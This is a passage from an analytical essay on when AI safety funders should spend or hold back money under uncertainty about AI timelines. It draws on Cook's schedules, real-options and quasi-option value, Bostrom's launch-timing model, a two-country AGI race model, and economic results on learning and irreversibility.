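Cook computes the best schedule for one credence, then supposes that the funder adopts another. He compares the utility of the old schedule with that of the best new one, both under the new credence. He does this for the model with money and for an alternative model in which the funder has a stock of *capacity*, such as skills, people and trust. Unused capacity grows quickly, at 40% a year at first, but the funder can use it up in bursts of direct safety work that soon lose their value.

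For the medium level of difficulty, Cook gives these utilities for a funder certain of one timeline model:

| What the funder now believes | Utility of the schedule for short timelines | Utility of the schedule for medium timelines | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (money) | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Medium timelines (money) | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Short timelines (capacity) | 0.134 | 0.113 | 18% |
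| Medium timelines (capacity) | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The summary at the top of the same post gives a 40% gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. These gains are close in size to the table's figures for money, but the directions are reversed. The table is more likely to be right, because dividing the utilities reproduces its percentages to within two points and because Cook's discussion of the results agrees with it. He writes that people already convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from better forecasts, and that the largest gains occur when these people are wrong and the safety problem is hard. Anyone who quotes only the summary will therefore probably draw the wrong conclusion about which mistake is worse.

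The summary also says that the gains are greater for capacity than for money. This is true for a funder that moves to medium timelines (45% for capacity against 35% for money) but not for one that moves to short timelines (18% against 20%).

Planning for short timelines by mistake loses a lot of utility because early spending gives up years of growth. Cook explains the 45% the same way, since capacity grows faster than money in his model. The two mistakes are closer in absolute terms. With money, wrongly planning for short timelines lowers utility by 4.5 points, and wrongly planning for medium timelines lowers it by 3.5.

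Cook finds little or no gain from computing a new schedule when the funder's credence moves by less than 10 percentage points, and very little gain even when it moves from 40% to 60%. In some regions of the money model, a small increase in the credence in short timelines can still push the schedule strongly towards early spending.

### What a funder in doubt could expect to gain

Few funders switch from being certain of one model to being certain of the other, so the 20% and 35% figures overstate what a typical funder would gain. Cook's utilities also show what a funder who is unsure which model is right could expect, because a schedule's utility under a mixture of the two models is the weighted average of its utilities under each.

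A funder with money might assign 50% probability to each model. If it follows the schedule for medium timelines, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.178 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.175. If it learned at the start which model was right, it could use the right schedule each time and expect 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.1925, which is 10% more. A schedule designed for the mixture would yield at least 0.175, so perfect information is worth at most 10% to this funder. For any other probabilities, the same calculation gives at most about 11%, or about 0.02 in utility.

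Realistic signals are worth less. Suppose the funder starts at 40% for short timelines and can get the signal from the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves its credence to either 67% or 25%. For simplicity, suppose also that it can choose only between Cook's two schedules. It would follow the medium one at 40% and at 25%, and switch to the short one at 67%. The signal raises its expected utility from 0.1744 to 0.1774, a gain of 1.7%. A signal too weak to lift its credence above 56% would gain it nothing, because it would never switch. With intermediate schedules it could make smaller adjustments, but each would also gain little.

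All of these figures assume that the news comes before the funder has spent anything. A funder that spends 30% of its capital a year because it expects short timelines, and earns 8.5% on the rest, has 44% of its money left after three years. If it then finds out that timelines are longer, it can't recover the growth it gave up. A funder that learns late that timelines are short still has its money but must spend it quickly. The model lets spending jump immediately from 3% to 35% of capital with no loss of quality beyond the usual diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer mention that returns could depend on how fast the funder scales up, but they left this out to keep the model simple. Late news would be worth less if the model penalized rapid scaling.

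On the other hand, Cook's extension includes only two timeline models. A funder that takes seriously both arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2070 has more to learn than the funder in Cook's extension. News may also change a funder's view of how hard the safety problem is. With a 2030 median, moving from the easy case to the hard one raises recommended spending from 25% to 35%, but with a 2040 median it cuts spending from 18% to 8% or less. Cook's extension holds difficulty fixed, so it leaves out the value of learning about timelines and difficulty together.

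### Inputs from 2022

The funding estimates went out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion across the effective altruism movement, which was then a major source of money for AI safety. Of this, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month. They put the AI share at about 15% and rounded it down to $4 billion. Without Bankman-Fried, 15% comes to about $2.3 billion. They also estimated that the movement's capital had grown by 21% a year since 2015, and they let the funder's money grow by 20% a year at first. Without his fortune, the movement's capital had grown by about 6% a year. In their own tests, a smaller endowment and slower growth both lowered the best rate of spending.

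Timelines have shortened since then, which has the opposite effect. In 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, 18 years ahead. In July 2026 it was October 2032, about six years ahead. A funder that accepts this median is therefore closer to the table's 2030 column, with its rates of 25% to 35%, than to the 2040 column. It can't simply copy those rates, because the stocks of research and influence and the amount of competition have also changed.

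Cook's short timeline model put roughly half its probability on AGI arriving before 2027, while the medium model put only about an eighth on it. A funder that gave the two models equal credence in December 2022, and has since learned only that AGI has not arrived, should now give the short model a little under 40%. A schedule based on a mixture of the two would already have allowed for this drop, but not for the evidence from AI progress since 2022, which would push the credence back up.

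### Has anyone solved the full problem?

Nobody seems to have published a version of this spending problem in which the funder's beliefs are part of the state and the funder accounts for later learning when setting each year's spending. The closest recent models each leave out part of this.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator divides computing power among research, safety and customers, subject to a deadline. The best path puts safety work early relative to customer use. Like the 2022 schedule, this path depends on time and doesn't respond to evidence. Bostrom (2026) examines when to launch superintelligence and finds that, for many inputs, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Developers or governments would make that decision, and the result doesn't show how a funder should spread its money over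 time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does not work out the value of the option to wait, which it leaves to future research.

Economists have a method that these models lack. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) models a saver who doesn't know which of several sets of probabilities governs the economy. The state includes the saver's wealth and their credences in each set, and the credences change with each observation. The paper examines when a best policy exists and can be computed. Unlike a funder of AI safety, the saver has no deadline and builds up no stock of safety knowledge, but the funder's problem could have the same form.

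Adding 50 levels of influence to the earlier grid of money, knowledge and beliefs gives about 2.6 million combinations at each date, which an ordinary computer can still handle. The modeller would also have to specify how likely each possible signal is under each timeline model, how fast a funder can increase its spending, and what money can buy in the last months before AGI. The 2022 work has no estimates for the first two, and its estimate for the third is a guess, which changing the currency unit can reverse.

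## When is waiting for information worth its cost?

In Cook's model, a funder unsure which timeline model is right could gain up to about 10% by finding out before it spends anything. In practice, a funder usually has to hold money back while it waits for evidence, and AI may arrive in the meantime.

### The value of being able to wait

Economists developed two ways of valuing delay. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam when nobody yet knows how much the wild valley is worth. Because a government can build the dam later but cannot restore a flooded valley, an analysis that ignores what people will learn in the meantime undervalues preservation. Economists call the missing amount *quasi-option value*. In the second approach, known as *real options*, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986) and Avinash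 Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) treated a firm's chance to invest like a financial option, which its holder can use now or keep.

An example from Dixit and Pindyck shows how the two measures are related. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

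| Plan | Expected value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | $600.0 |
| Commit today to building next year | $545.5 |
| Wait, and build next year only if the price rises | $772.7 |

The quasi-option value, which is the value of being free to respond to the price, is about $227, the difference between the last two rows. Postponing construction costs about $55, the difference between the first two rows, so the net gain from waiting is about $173. This net gain is the real-options measure. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, because the cost of delay may be larger.

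Waiting for information has value only if the firm can't fully undo its choice, doesn't know which choice is best, and gets the information while it can still act on it.

Ben Bernanke, later chair of the US Federal Reserve, added in 1983 that waiting is valuable only because the news about the investment might be bad. If the higher price in the example were $400 instead of $300, building now and waiting would both be worth $500 more, so the gap between them would stay the same. But the lower price does affect the gap, and if it were above about $135, the firm should build now because it would have little to regret.

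### Lost time is irreversible too

In the valley example, only building is irreversible, so irreversibility favours delay. For a safety funder, both spending and waiting are irreversible, because it can't recover spent money or lost time.

Waiting can reduce how much a funder learns even if AI doesn't arrive during the wait. In the deadline model, a funder that spends $400 million in each of two years gains about 12 units of knowledge. If it skips the first year and spends everything in the second, including 10% interest, it gains only 7.5. The funder could reduce the loss by spreading the saved money over more years, but it may not have those years. Keeping options open is therefore not a sufficient reason to save, because saving also gives up the option of an early year's research.

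### A project for short timelines

Suppose a project costs 30 and brings benefits worth 80 if timelines are short and nothing if they are long. Its net value is +50 in the short case and −30 in the long case, and the funder thinks the two are equally likely. If the funder waits a year, it will learn which is true. But if timelines are short, AI arrives during that year with probability h, and a project that hasn't started by then becomes useless. If timelines are long, AI will not arrive that year. For simplicity, a project started now brings its full benefit even if AI arrives within the year.

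Value of starting now = 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10

Value of waiting = 0.5 × (1 − h) × 50 = 25(1 − h)

Waiting is better by 15 − 25h, where h is the probability that AI arrives first. The 15 comes from avoiding a loss of 30 half the time, and the 25h is the expected benefit lost because AI might arrive first. Waiting is therefore best if h is below 60%.

The funder's overall probability of arrival that year is half of h, because the long case adds nothing to it, so the 60% limit on h corresponds to an overall risk of 30%. A funder that applied its overall risk equally to both cases would calculate that it could tolerate an overall risk of 60%, twice the correct figure. With an overall risk of 40%, it would expect 15 from waiting, so it would wait. But h would then be 80%, and waiting would be worth 5, half the value of starting now. The error arises because AI is most likely to arrive during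 the wait in the case where the project was needed.

The same correlation makes waiting safer for projects that pay off only if timelines are long, such as a ten-year training programme. Suppose such a programme is worth +50 if timelines are long and −30 if they are short. Starting now is again worth 10. For any h, waiting is worth 25, minus any value the programme loses from a year's delay. If AI arrives during the wait, timelines were short and the funder would not have started the programme anyway, so it loses nothing.

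The hazard also makes the size of the good news matter. In the factory example, the size of the higher price made no difference to whether the firm should wait. Here, doubling the gain in the short case from 50 to 100 lowers the limit on h from 60% to 30%, because the funder has more to lose if AI arrives first. Reducing the loss in the long case also lowers the limit. If the project lost only 10 there, perhaps because part of the work would still be useful, the limit would be 20%.

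### How good does the information have to be?

Few signals reveal the truth in a year. Suppose instead that the funder gets a signal that is right with probability a in both cases, and that it starts the project only if the signal indicates short timelines. Waiting is then worth

25a(1 − h) − 15(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the signal | Waiting is best if h is below | Equivalent overall risk for the year |
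|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 35% | 18% |
| 70% | 17% | 9% |
| 62.5% or less | Never | – |

Kokotajlo's distribution implies a current yearly risk of about 12%. If all of that risk came from the short case, the signal would have to be right about 74% of the time to justify waiting.

The signal from the earlier section on evidence, an AI system completing a month-long research project without help, does not quite meet the standard. It had a 60% chance of appearing within the year under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones. For this project, waiting for the signal is worth 15(1 − h) − 3, which exceeds 10 only if h is below 13%. The short model in the earlier section gave a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, or about 15% a year, so h is slightly too high. The funder should therefore start now, although the difference in value is very small.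 If the funder expected to learn only whether AI had arrived, waiting would never be better than starting now.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls waiting for experts to agree "not viable" because disagreement may last until events settle the question. Agreement would then come too late to use, which fails the third condition. The report recommends that funders pay for research that reduces the uncertainty relevant to their decisions. Such research could make next year's signal in the table more accurate, or bring it forward so that the funder runs less risk while waiting.

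Real-options models allow for news that arrives continuously. Under standard assumptions, a firm should invest only when a project's value reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

Here r is the discount rate, μ is the expected growth of the project's value, and σ measures how unpredictably that value moves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses this rule in a model of firms adopting AI, with r at 10% and μ at 2.5%. If σ is 20%, the firm should invest only once the project is worth at least 1.90 times its cost.

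As in the resource depletion models, a risk of losing the opportunity adds to the discount rate. A risk of 15% a year lowers the required ratio to 1.41, and 30% a year lowers it to 1.30. A funder that used the rule for a firm without a deadline would therefore reject projects it should start. Even these lower ratios are too strict for a project aimed at short timelines, because they are calculated as if the risk of losing the opportunity were unrelated to the project's value.

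### Waiting for conditions to improve

A funder may also wait because its money earns interest, because researchers will have better tools, or because others will have solved some of the preliminary problems. None of these reasons depends on new information, so a funder that already knew the arrival date might still wait, and it could write the delay into a fixed schedule. To distinguish these reasons from waiting for information, one can ask whether the funder would still wait if it were certain to learn nothing in the meantime.

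Gan calculates the value of this second kind of waiting for a pause in AI development. During a pause, safety researchers add knowledge that reduces every later danger, but the current model may still cause a catastrophe. The net benefit of one more month is

m·A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the current model. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 of that hazard. Later months are worth less, and after month 16 pausing increases the danger, because the current model is already risky and little development remains for new knowledge to protect.

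More capable models could make safety research more productive, which might favour a later pause. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety. At the start of the period, this pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best starting date does not change. If half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best date moves by only two months. With both changes, the best start is month 9, and the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The planner knows all these quantities from the beginning, so the delay comes entirely from changing conditions.

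### Bostrom's launch date

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the launch of superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. In the basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. Safety work reduces the chance of failure by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes.

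The best time to launch is when the chance of failure has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is now the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The limits in the second column below come from this formula, and the waits are Bostrom's.

| Yearly fall in the risk of failure | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
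|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits in this model are longest at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch, and risk aversion. He also lets safety progress speed up once researchers can study a finished AGI system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and an immediate launch would have a 50% chance of failure. The risk falls by 10% a year until AGI exists, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. All of these results describe waiting for conditions to improve. The planner knows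 the risk and how it will fall, and can choose the launch date at the start.

Only the model of safety testing involves new information. In that model, the planner begins the final phase believing that the chance of failure is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. Under Bayes' rule, it falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if the system fails. The planner then decides whether to launch or keep working, so the solution is a feedback policy like the one in the Bellman equation.

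Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial beliefs but no tests. Testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes because the launch comes earlier and sometimes because the risk at launch is lower. The percentage gains are small, which he attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive. He also notes that tests help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

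Bostrom's planner can postpone the launch, but a developer may launch while a safety funder is still waiting. The planner's main risk from waiting is ordinary mortality, at about 2.5% a year. The corresponding risk for a funder is that AI arrives in a given year, which is several times more likely by many current forecasts.

### Starting with a small project

A funder can often start part of a project now and decide on the rest later. Whether this helps depends on what the first part achieves. Suppose the funder in the earlier example can spend 6 of the 30 now and, if timelines prove short, the other 24 after a year. If the first 20% of the money bought exactly 20% of the benefit, the plan would be worth 2 + 20(1 − h), which is a weighted average of the values of starting now and waiting. All three options have the same value when h is 60%. For any other h, either starting now or waiting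 is better than the mixture.

Now suppose the first 20% of the money buys 40% of the benefit, because the funder can begin with the most useful work. If timelines are short, the pilot yields a net 26 even if AI arrives within the year, and the finished project yields 50 if it doesn't. If timelines are long, the funder loses 6. The expected value is

0.5 × [26h + 50(1 − h)] − 0.5 × 6 = 22 − 12h

The pilot is now the best of the three options whenever h is above 23%. At the old break-even point of 60%, it is worth 14.8, compared with 10 for either starting everything or waiting. Returns diminish even faster in the deadline model, where the first 20% of a year's money buys about 62% of that year's knowledge. A funder who is unsure about timelines should therefore often start small instead of funding everything or waiting.

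Tewari studies the same three choices for a company that may install an AI system. Full deployment earns money immediately but locks the company into an arrangement that captures only part of later AI progress. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing from it. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it prepares the company to use whatever AI systems exist in the next period. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when this preparation raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs.

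In one numerical case, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as capable by the next period. The pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014. Deployment beats the pilot only if the installed system captures at least 48% of the expected improvement. If AI is expected to become 2.4 times as capable, the pilot is worth 0.726 and the threshold rises to 73%. Faster progress can therefore make a pilot more valuable while making it harder to justify deploying today's technology.

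A safety funder can similarly ask how much of a grant's result would remain useful after AI changes. Training researchers or building evaluation tools that work on many models may help a later programme, while a detailed study of one system may not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also recommends investments that are valuable across several scenarios, and gives safety and evaluation infrastructure as an example for AI laboratories.

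Tewari's numbers are illustrative, and he works for an investment firm that focuses on AI. The pilot he models gives no evidence about whether the full project is worthwhile. He lists this as a limitation, because a real pilot may provide evidence as well as skills. The case for a pilot is even stronger if it would show whether the project is worthwhile and waiting alone would not.

### When a rival may move first

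Rivalry can remove the value of waiting even when all three conditions seem to hold. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two countries racing to deploy AGI. The winner takes most of the prize, but a misaligned system would ruin both. Writing V for the prize, D for the cost of ruin, I for the cost of deployment, π for the chance that the system is safe and S for the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second, the payoffs are

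Lead = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follow = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

Ruin lowers the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it has no effect on which is larger. Suppose the prize is worth 60, deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and the country that comes second gets nothing. If ruin is a loss of 100, leading is worth −30 and following −50. If ruin is a loss of 1,000, leading is worth −480 and following −500. Leading is better by 20 in both cases, although both countries would prefer that nobody deployed. Learning how bad a catastrophe would be has no value to either country, because it would not change the decision.

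Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that makes people take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. It could speed the race up if each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%. Its advantage from leading then rises from 30 to 120 if the loss from ruin rises from 100 to 1,000.

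The result depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of success. If a country's restraint led its rival to take more time, and this raised the rival's chance of success from 50% to 60%, following would be worth −40 with the smaller loss from ruin and −400 with the larger. The country should still lead in the smaller case but hold back in the larger one, so the severity of a catastrophe, and evidence about it, would again affect the decision.

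Tan examines other changes that would restore the value of waiting. If the two countries agreed to share the prize equally, neither would gain by deploying first. A large enough penalty on the leader alone would also work. In the numerical example, an extra private loss of 50 in the event of ruin lowers the value of leading from −30 to −55, below the −50 from following. Courts might not be able to collect after a catastrophe, so Tan suggests developers could post collateral beforehand. Reliable monitoring could help while the rival is far from AGI, but could set off a sprint once one side sees that the other is close.

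Safety funders can lose opportunities to others, though they do not compete for a single prize in this way. Cook and Corlouer expect influence over AI developers to become more expensive as more groups seek it. If a year's delay reduced the short-timelines project's gain from 50 to 40, waiting would be worth 20(1 − h), and the highest tolerable h would fall from 60% to 50%.

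## Does expecting to learn favour holding back or spending early?

A funder deciding on one project can start it, wait or run a pilot. Most funders also have to set a total budget for the year, and expecting to know more next year can raise or lower that total. Saved money becomes more valuable if the funder will later know how best to use it, which is a reason to spend less now. But the funder may also need to save less if it will use the money better, so it could spend more now. It may also have to spend early to be able to respond to what it learns.

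Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting to learn can favour either holding back or spending early, and worked out what determines which. Earlier work by Arrow, Fisher and Henry on irreversible choices, such as flooding a valley, had seemed to settle the question in favour of keeping options open.

### How the value of savings changes with beliefs

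Epstein compares two planners who start with the same beliefs, face the same choices, and differ only in how much they will learn before their second decision. One signal is more informative than another if anyone, facing any decision, would do at least as well with it.

His condition concerns the *marginal value* of what the planner carries forward, meaning how much one more dollar next period would add to the expected result. That value depends on what the planner believes by then, so one can plot it as a curve against the belief b. A better signal spreads the planner's later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the curve bends upwards (is convex), this raises the average value of a saved dollar and the planner should save more, while if it bends downwards (is concave), the planner should save less. If the curve bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, the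 answer depends on the particular signal.

In the three-period example, the prospect of a perfect signal lowered first-period spending from 0.444 to 0.407. The marginal value of saved money is proportional to g(b), the factor that converts savings into expected knowledge. Because g(b) curves upwards, its average is higher with a perfect signal than with none, so saved money is worth more on average.

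The example is a special case of a savings problem that Epstein solved. A person spreads wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on savings before deciding how much to keep for the third. For the AI funder, this return is either 1 or 0, because money kept for period 3 is fully usable if AI comes late and worthless if it comes early. Epstein's answer depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. Better information raises saving if doubling a period's spending cuts that benefit by less than half (relative risk aversion below 1), lowers saving if it cuts the benefit by more than half, and has no effect if it cuts the benefit by exactly half.

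In the deadline model, spending x produces x^η units of knowledge, so the equivalent of relative risk aversion is 1 − η, which is always below 1. Expecting to learn the date therefore favours holding back, as long as the chance of success is proportional to knowledge and spending can change freely. The effect can be small. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 instead of the square root, a perfect signal lowers first-period spending only from 0.422 to 0.404.

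Other cases in Epstein's paper show how the order of decisions can matter. A firm that can buy machines now, or later at a higher price, should order fewer now if it expects to learn more about demand. But suppose the firm has to order all its machines before it hires any workers, and will learn more about the price of its product in between. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the firm should order fewer machines, because it can make up a shortage by hiring. If workers are a poor substitute, it should order more, because otherwise it couldn't expand if the news about the price was good. A safety funder that has to build organisations before it knows how much research it will need is in much the same position.

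### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether expecting better science justifies more caution today. In their model, society consumes a potentially toxic product in two periods. The harm comes later and equals an unknown severity multiplied by the total amount consumed that has not decayed. Researchers learn something about the severity between the two periods.

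Better research lets society choose its later consumption more wisely, so society will be better off on average and has less reason to go without today. But it will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which makes its future more variable as seen from today. Some people respond to a more variable future by keeping more in hand. The outcome depends on two properties of the function v, which gives the value society puts on an amount s of later consumption:

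A = −v″ / v′ (absolute risk aversion)

P = −v‴ / v″ (absolute prudence)

Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble. Prudence, a concept Miles Kimball introduced in 1990, measures how strongly a risk to future income makes someone save. If v‴ is zero, a person can dislike gambles without saving more when the future becomes riskier.

Gollier and his co-authors found that better information reduces consumption today only if prudence, P, is at least twice risk aversion, A. For v = √s, A is 1/(2s) and P is 3/(2s), so prudence is three times risk aversion and the condition holds. With a logarithmic v, prudence is exactly twice risk aversion and information has no effect. The logarithmic case is also the dividing line in Epstein's savings problem. In a numerical version with v close to a square root, first-period consumption falls from 10 to 4 when the scientists' message is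 70% reliable instead of uninformative. If v instead has a relative risk aversion of 2, the same improvement raises consumption.

The condition is necessary, but it is sufficient only if v belongs to a family that includes the power, logarithmic and exponential functions, or if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any other v, more information is a reason for caution under some risks and signals and a reason to consume more under others.

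A safety funder choosing between two possible arrival dates has a risk with two outcomes, but it fails other assumptions of the theorem:

- The function v must be concave, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The S-shaped success curve is not concave in its lower half.
- Society always gets to make its second decision, whereas AI may arrive before the funder makes its own.
- Society can change its consumption freely between periods, apart from being unable to consume a negative amount. A funder may be unable to expand quickly.

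In the toxic product model, "precaution" means consuming less, but for a funder it could mean either saving money or doing the opposite and funding more safety research now. The square-root funder in the three-period example satisfies P > 2A and does less research in the first period when it expects a signal. The theorem therefore does not support a general rule that expecting better evidence calls for earlier safety work.

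### The climate precedent

Climate economists argued about the same question in the 1990s. Because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, many economists concluded that governments should cut emissions more if they expected to learn more about the damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, also considered that spending on pollution control is hard to reverse. A government that expects to learn may want to emit less today, to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be unnecessary.

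Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a coal-burning utility that has to install scrubbers. The utility can't recover their cost if the pollution proves harmless, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to acting now. Permanent damage biases the analysis in the opposite direction. Pindyck also summarises an earlier model by Kolstad in which the pollutant never disappears. In that model, faster learning lowers first-period emissions if society can recover the cost of emission controls. If part of that cost is sunk, faster learning could raise or lower those emissions.

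Epstein's theorem did not settle the matter because, as Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, even the simplest model of warming meets neither his condition for more caution nor his condition for less. The working-paper version also included an empirical model in which, for most parameter values, the possibility of better information was a reason to cut emissions less today. People advising governments commonly assumed the opposite. In several well-known climate models, learning hardly mattered. Gollier and his co-authors suggest this may be because those models used logarithmic utility, for which the two effects of information cancel.

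A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings problem, that unwillingness corresponds to high relative risk aversion.

For a safety funder, research that goes out of date is like the unneeded scrubbers, and a year without building any capacity is like a year of emissions. The funder has to compare how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is to regret each one once the news arrives.

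The comparison has limits. A government that has emitted too much can usually still cut harder later, at a higher cost, but a funder that lacks capacity when AI is about to arrive may have no later period in which to catch up. Emissions also add directly to the damage, whereas waiting in the deadline model doesn't bring arrival closer.

Climate economists also looked for policies that avoid some of the conflict. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave more flexibility. Fixed-term grants can give a funder similar flexibility, though an organisation that can't count on renewal may find it harder to recruit.

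### When spending cannot grow quickly

The three-period funder could spend any amount it had left as soon as the signal arrived. Real funders usually face a *ramp-up limit* on how fast they can increase spending and still get useful work. In an extreme version, spending can't rise from one period to the next. The best fixed schedule of 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111 already meets this limit, so its value is still 1.500.

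If a funder expects a perfect signal and spends only 0.407 in the first period, it will want to spend the remaining 0.593 at once when the signal indicates early arrival. But the limit lets it use only 0.407, and the rest will be worthless. Under the limit, this plan has a value of 1.501, so holding back for the signal loses nearly all the value the signal could have added.

The best policy is to spend 0.500 in the first period. After early news, the funder can then spend the other half in period 2, for a total of 1.414 units of knowledge. After late news, it spends 0.250 in each of the last two periods and ends with 1.707. The average is 1.561, close to the 1.568 it could get without the limit. Expecting the signal lowered first-period spending from 0.444 to 0.407 when there was no limit, but with the limit it raises first-period spending to 0.500.

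| Accuracy of the signal | First-period spending without a limit | First-period spending if spending can never rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 60% | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| 80% | 0.430 | 0.487 |
| 90% | 0.420 | 0.496 |
| 100% | 0.407 | 0.500 |

Weak signals matter more under the limit. Without it, a 60% signal changes first-period spending by about 0.001, which a funder could ignore. With the limit, the change is about 0.016 in the other direction.

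Epstein's marginal values explain the reversal. Suppose a funder plans to spend 0.444 in the first period and is considering saving slightly more. If no signal is coming, each extra unit of budget saved would add knowledge at a rate of 0.75, the same as spending it in period 1. With a perfect signal, the rate is 0.95 after late news. After early news it is minus 0.75, because the saved money sits idle and the lower first-period budget reduces what the funder can spend in period 2. The average is only 0.10, so the funder should save less.

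Rolling re-planning does badly under this limit. The funder still spends 0.444 in the first period. After early news, it can spend only another 0.444 and ends with 1.333 units, the same as if it had not reacted. After late news, it spreads its money better than the fixed schedule and ends with 1.721 units instead of 1.667. Its expected value is 1.527, so it gets about 45% of the possible gain, compared with about 98% when there was no limit. All of that gain comes from learning that there is more time.

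A ban on any growth is unrealistic, and in this example the signal's effect depends on how much spending can grow. If spending can rise by exactly 25% from the first period to the second, the two effects cancel and the funder spends 0.444 with or without a perfect signal. Under a lower limit, the signal is a reason to spend more at the start, and under a higher one it is a reason to spend less. Once spending can rise by 46%, the limit no longer matters. These thresholds would change with other numbers. Earlier warning has the same effect as faster growth, because a funder that can expand by only 12% a year can grow by 25% in two years.

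The limit matters even when the earlier date is unlikely. If the funder gives that date a 10% chance, it spends 0.356 in the first period without a signal, and 0.428 with a perfect signal and no growth allowed.

The example does assume that cuts are harmless. A funder can halve its grants after good news about timelines, but the organisations that lose the money may have to dismiss staff they couldn't easily rehire. If cuts also do harm, early growth is harder to undo, which weakens the case for it.

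### Money and capacity

In the example, a funder can spend more in period 2 only if it spends more in period 1. Real funders can separate money from capacity (people, organisations and trust). They can keep money in an account until the news arrives, but they can't buy an experienced research team or the trust of officials or AI developers on the day they learn that timelines are short.

Expecting to learn can therefore favour spending early on capacity and holding back on everything else. A funder might pay now to train researchers and help several small organisations start, while keeping a reserve for the large projects they could run later. In Cook's capacity model, holding back from direct safety work means building capacity. The prospect of news didn't lead the funder to save in the fire alarm model either, and instead raised spending before the alarm sounded.

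The example gives a rough idea of what extra flexibility is worth. A funder that plans ahead for a perfect signal should pay up to about 0.9% of its budget to escape the limit on growth, because spending early already avoids most of the damage. For a funder that re-plans on a rolling basis, escaping the limit is worth as much as a budget increase of about 5%.

Capacity can also lose its value. A research team may be able to change topics when AI changes, but a campaign built for one election is useless after it. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things a dollar in 2028 cannot, because the US midterm elections will soon be over, the Trump administration is still forming its position on AI, and young people are choosing careers now. These are reasons to spend early even for a funder that expects to learn nothing. However, the paper is an appeal to donors and doesn't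 estimate how much less the later dollar would buy.

### How fast has AI safety funding grown?

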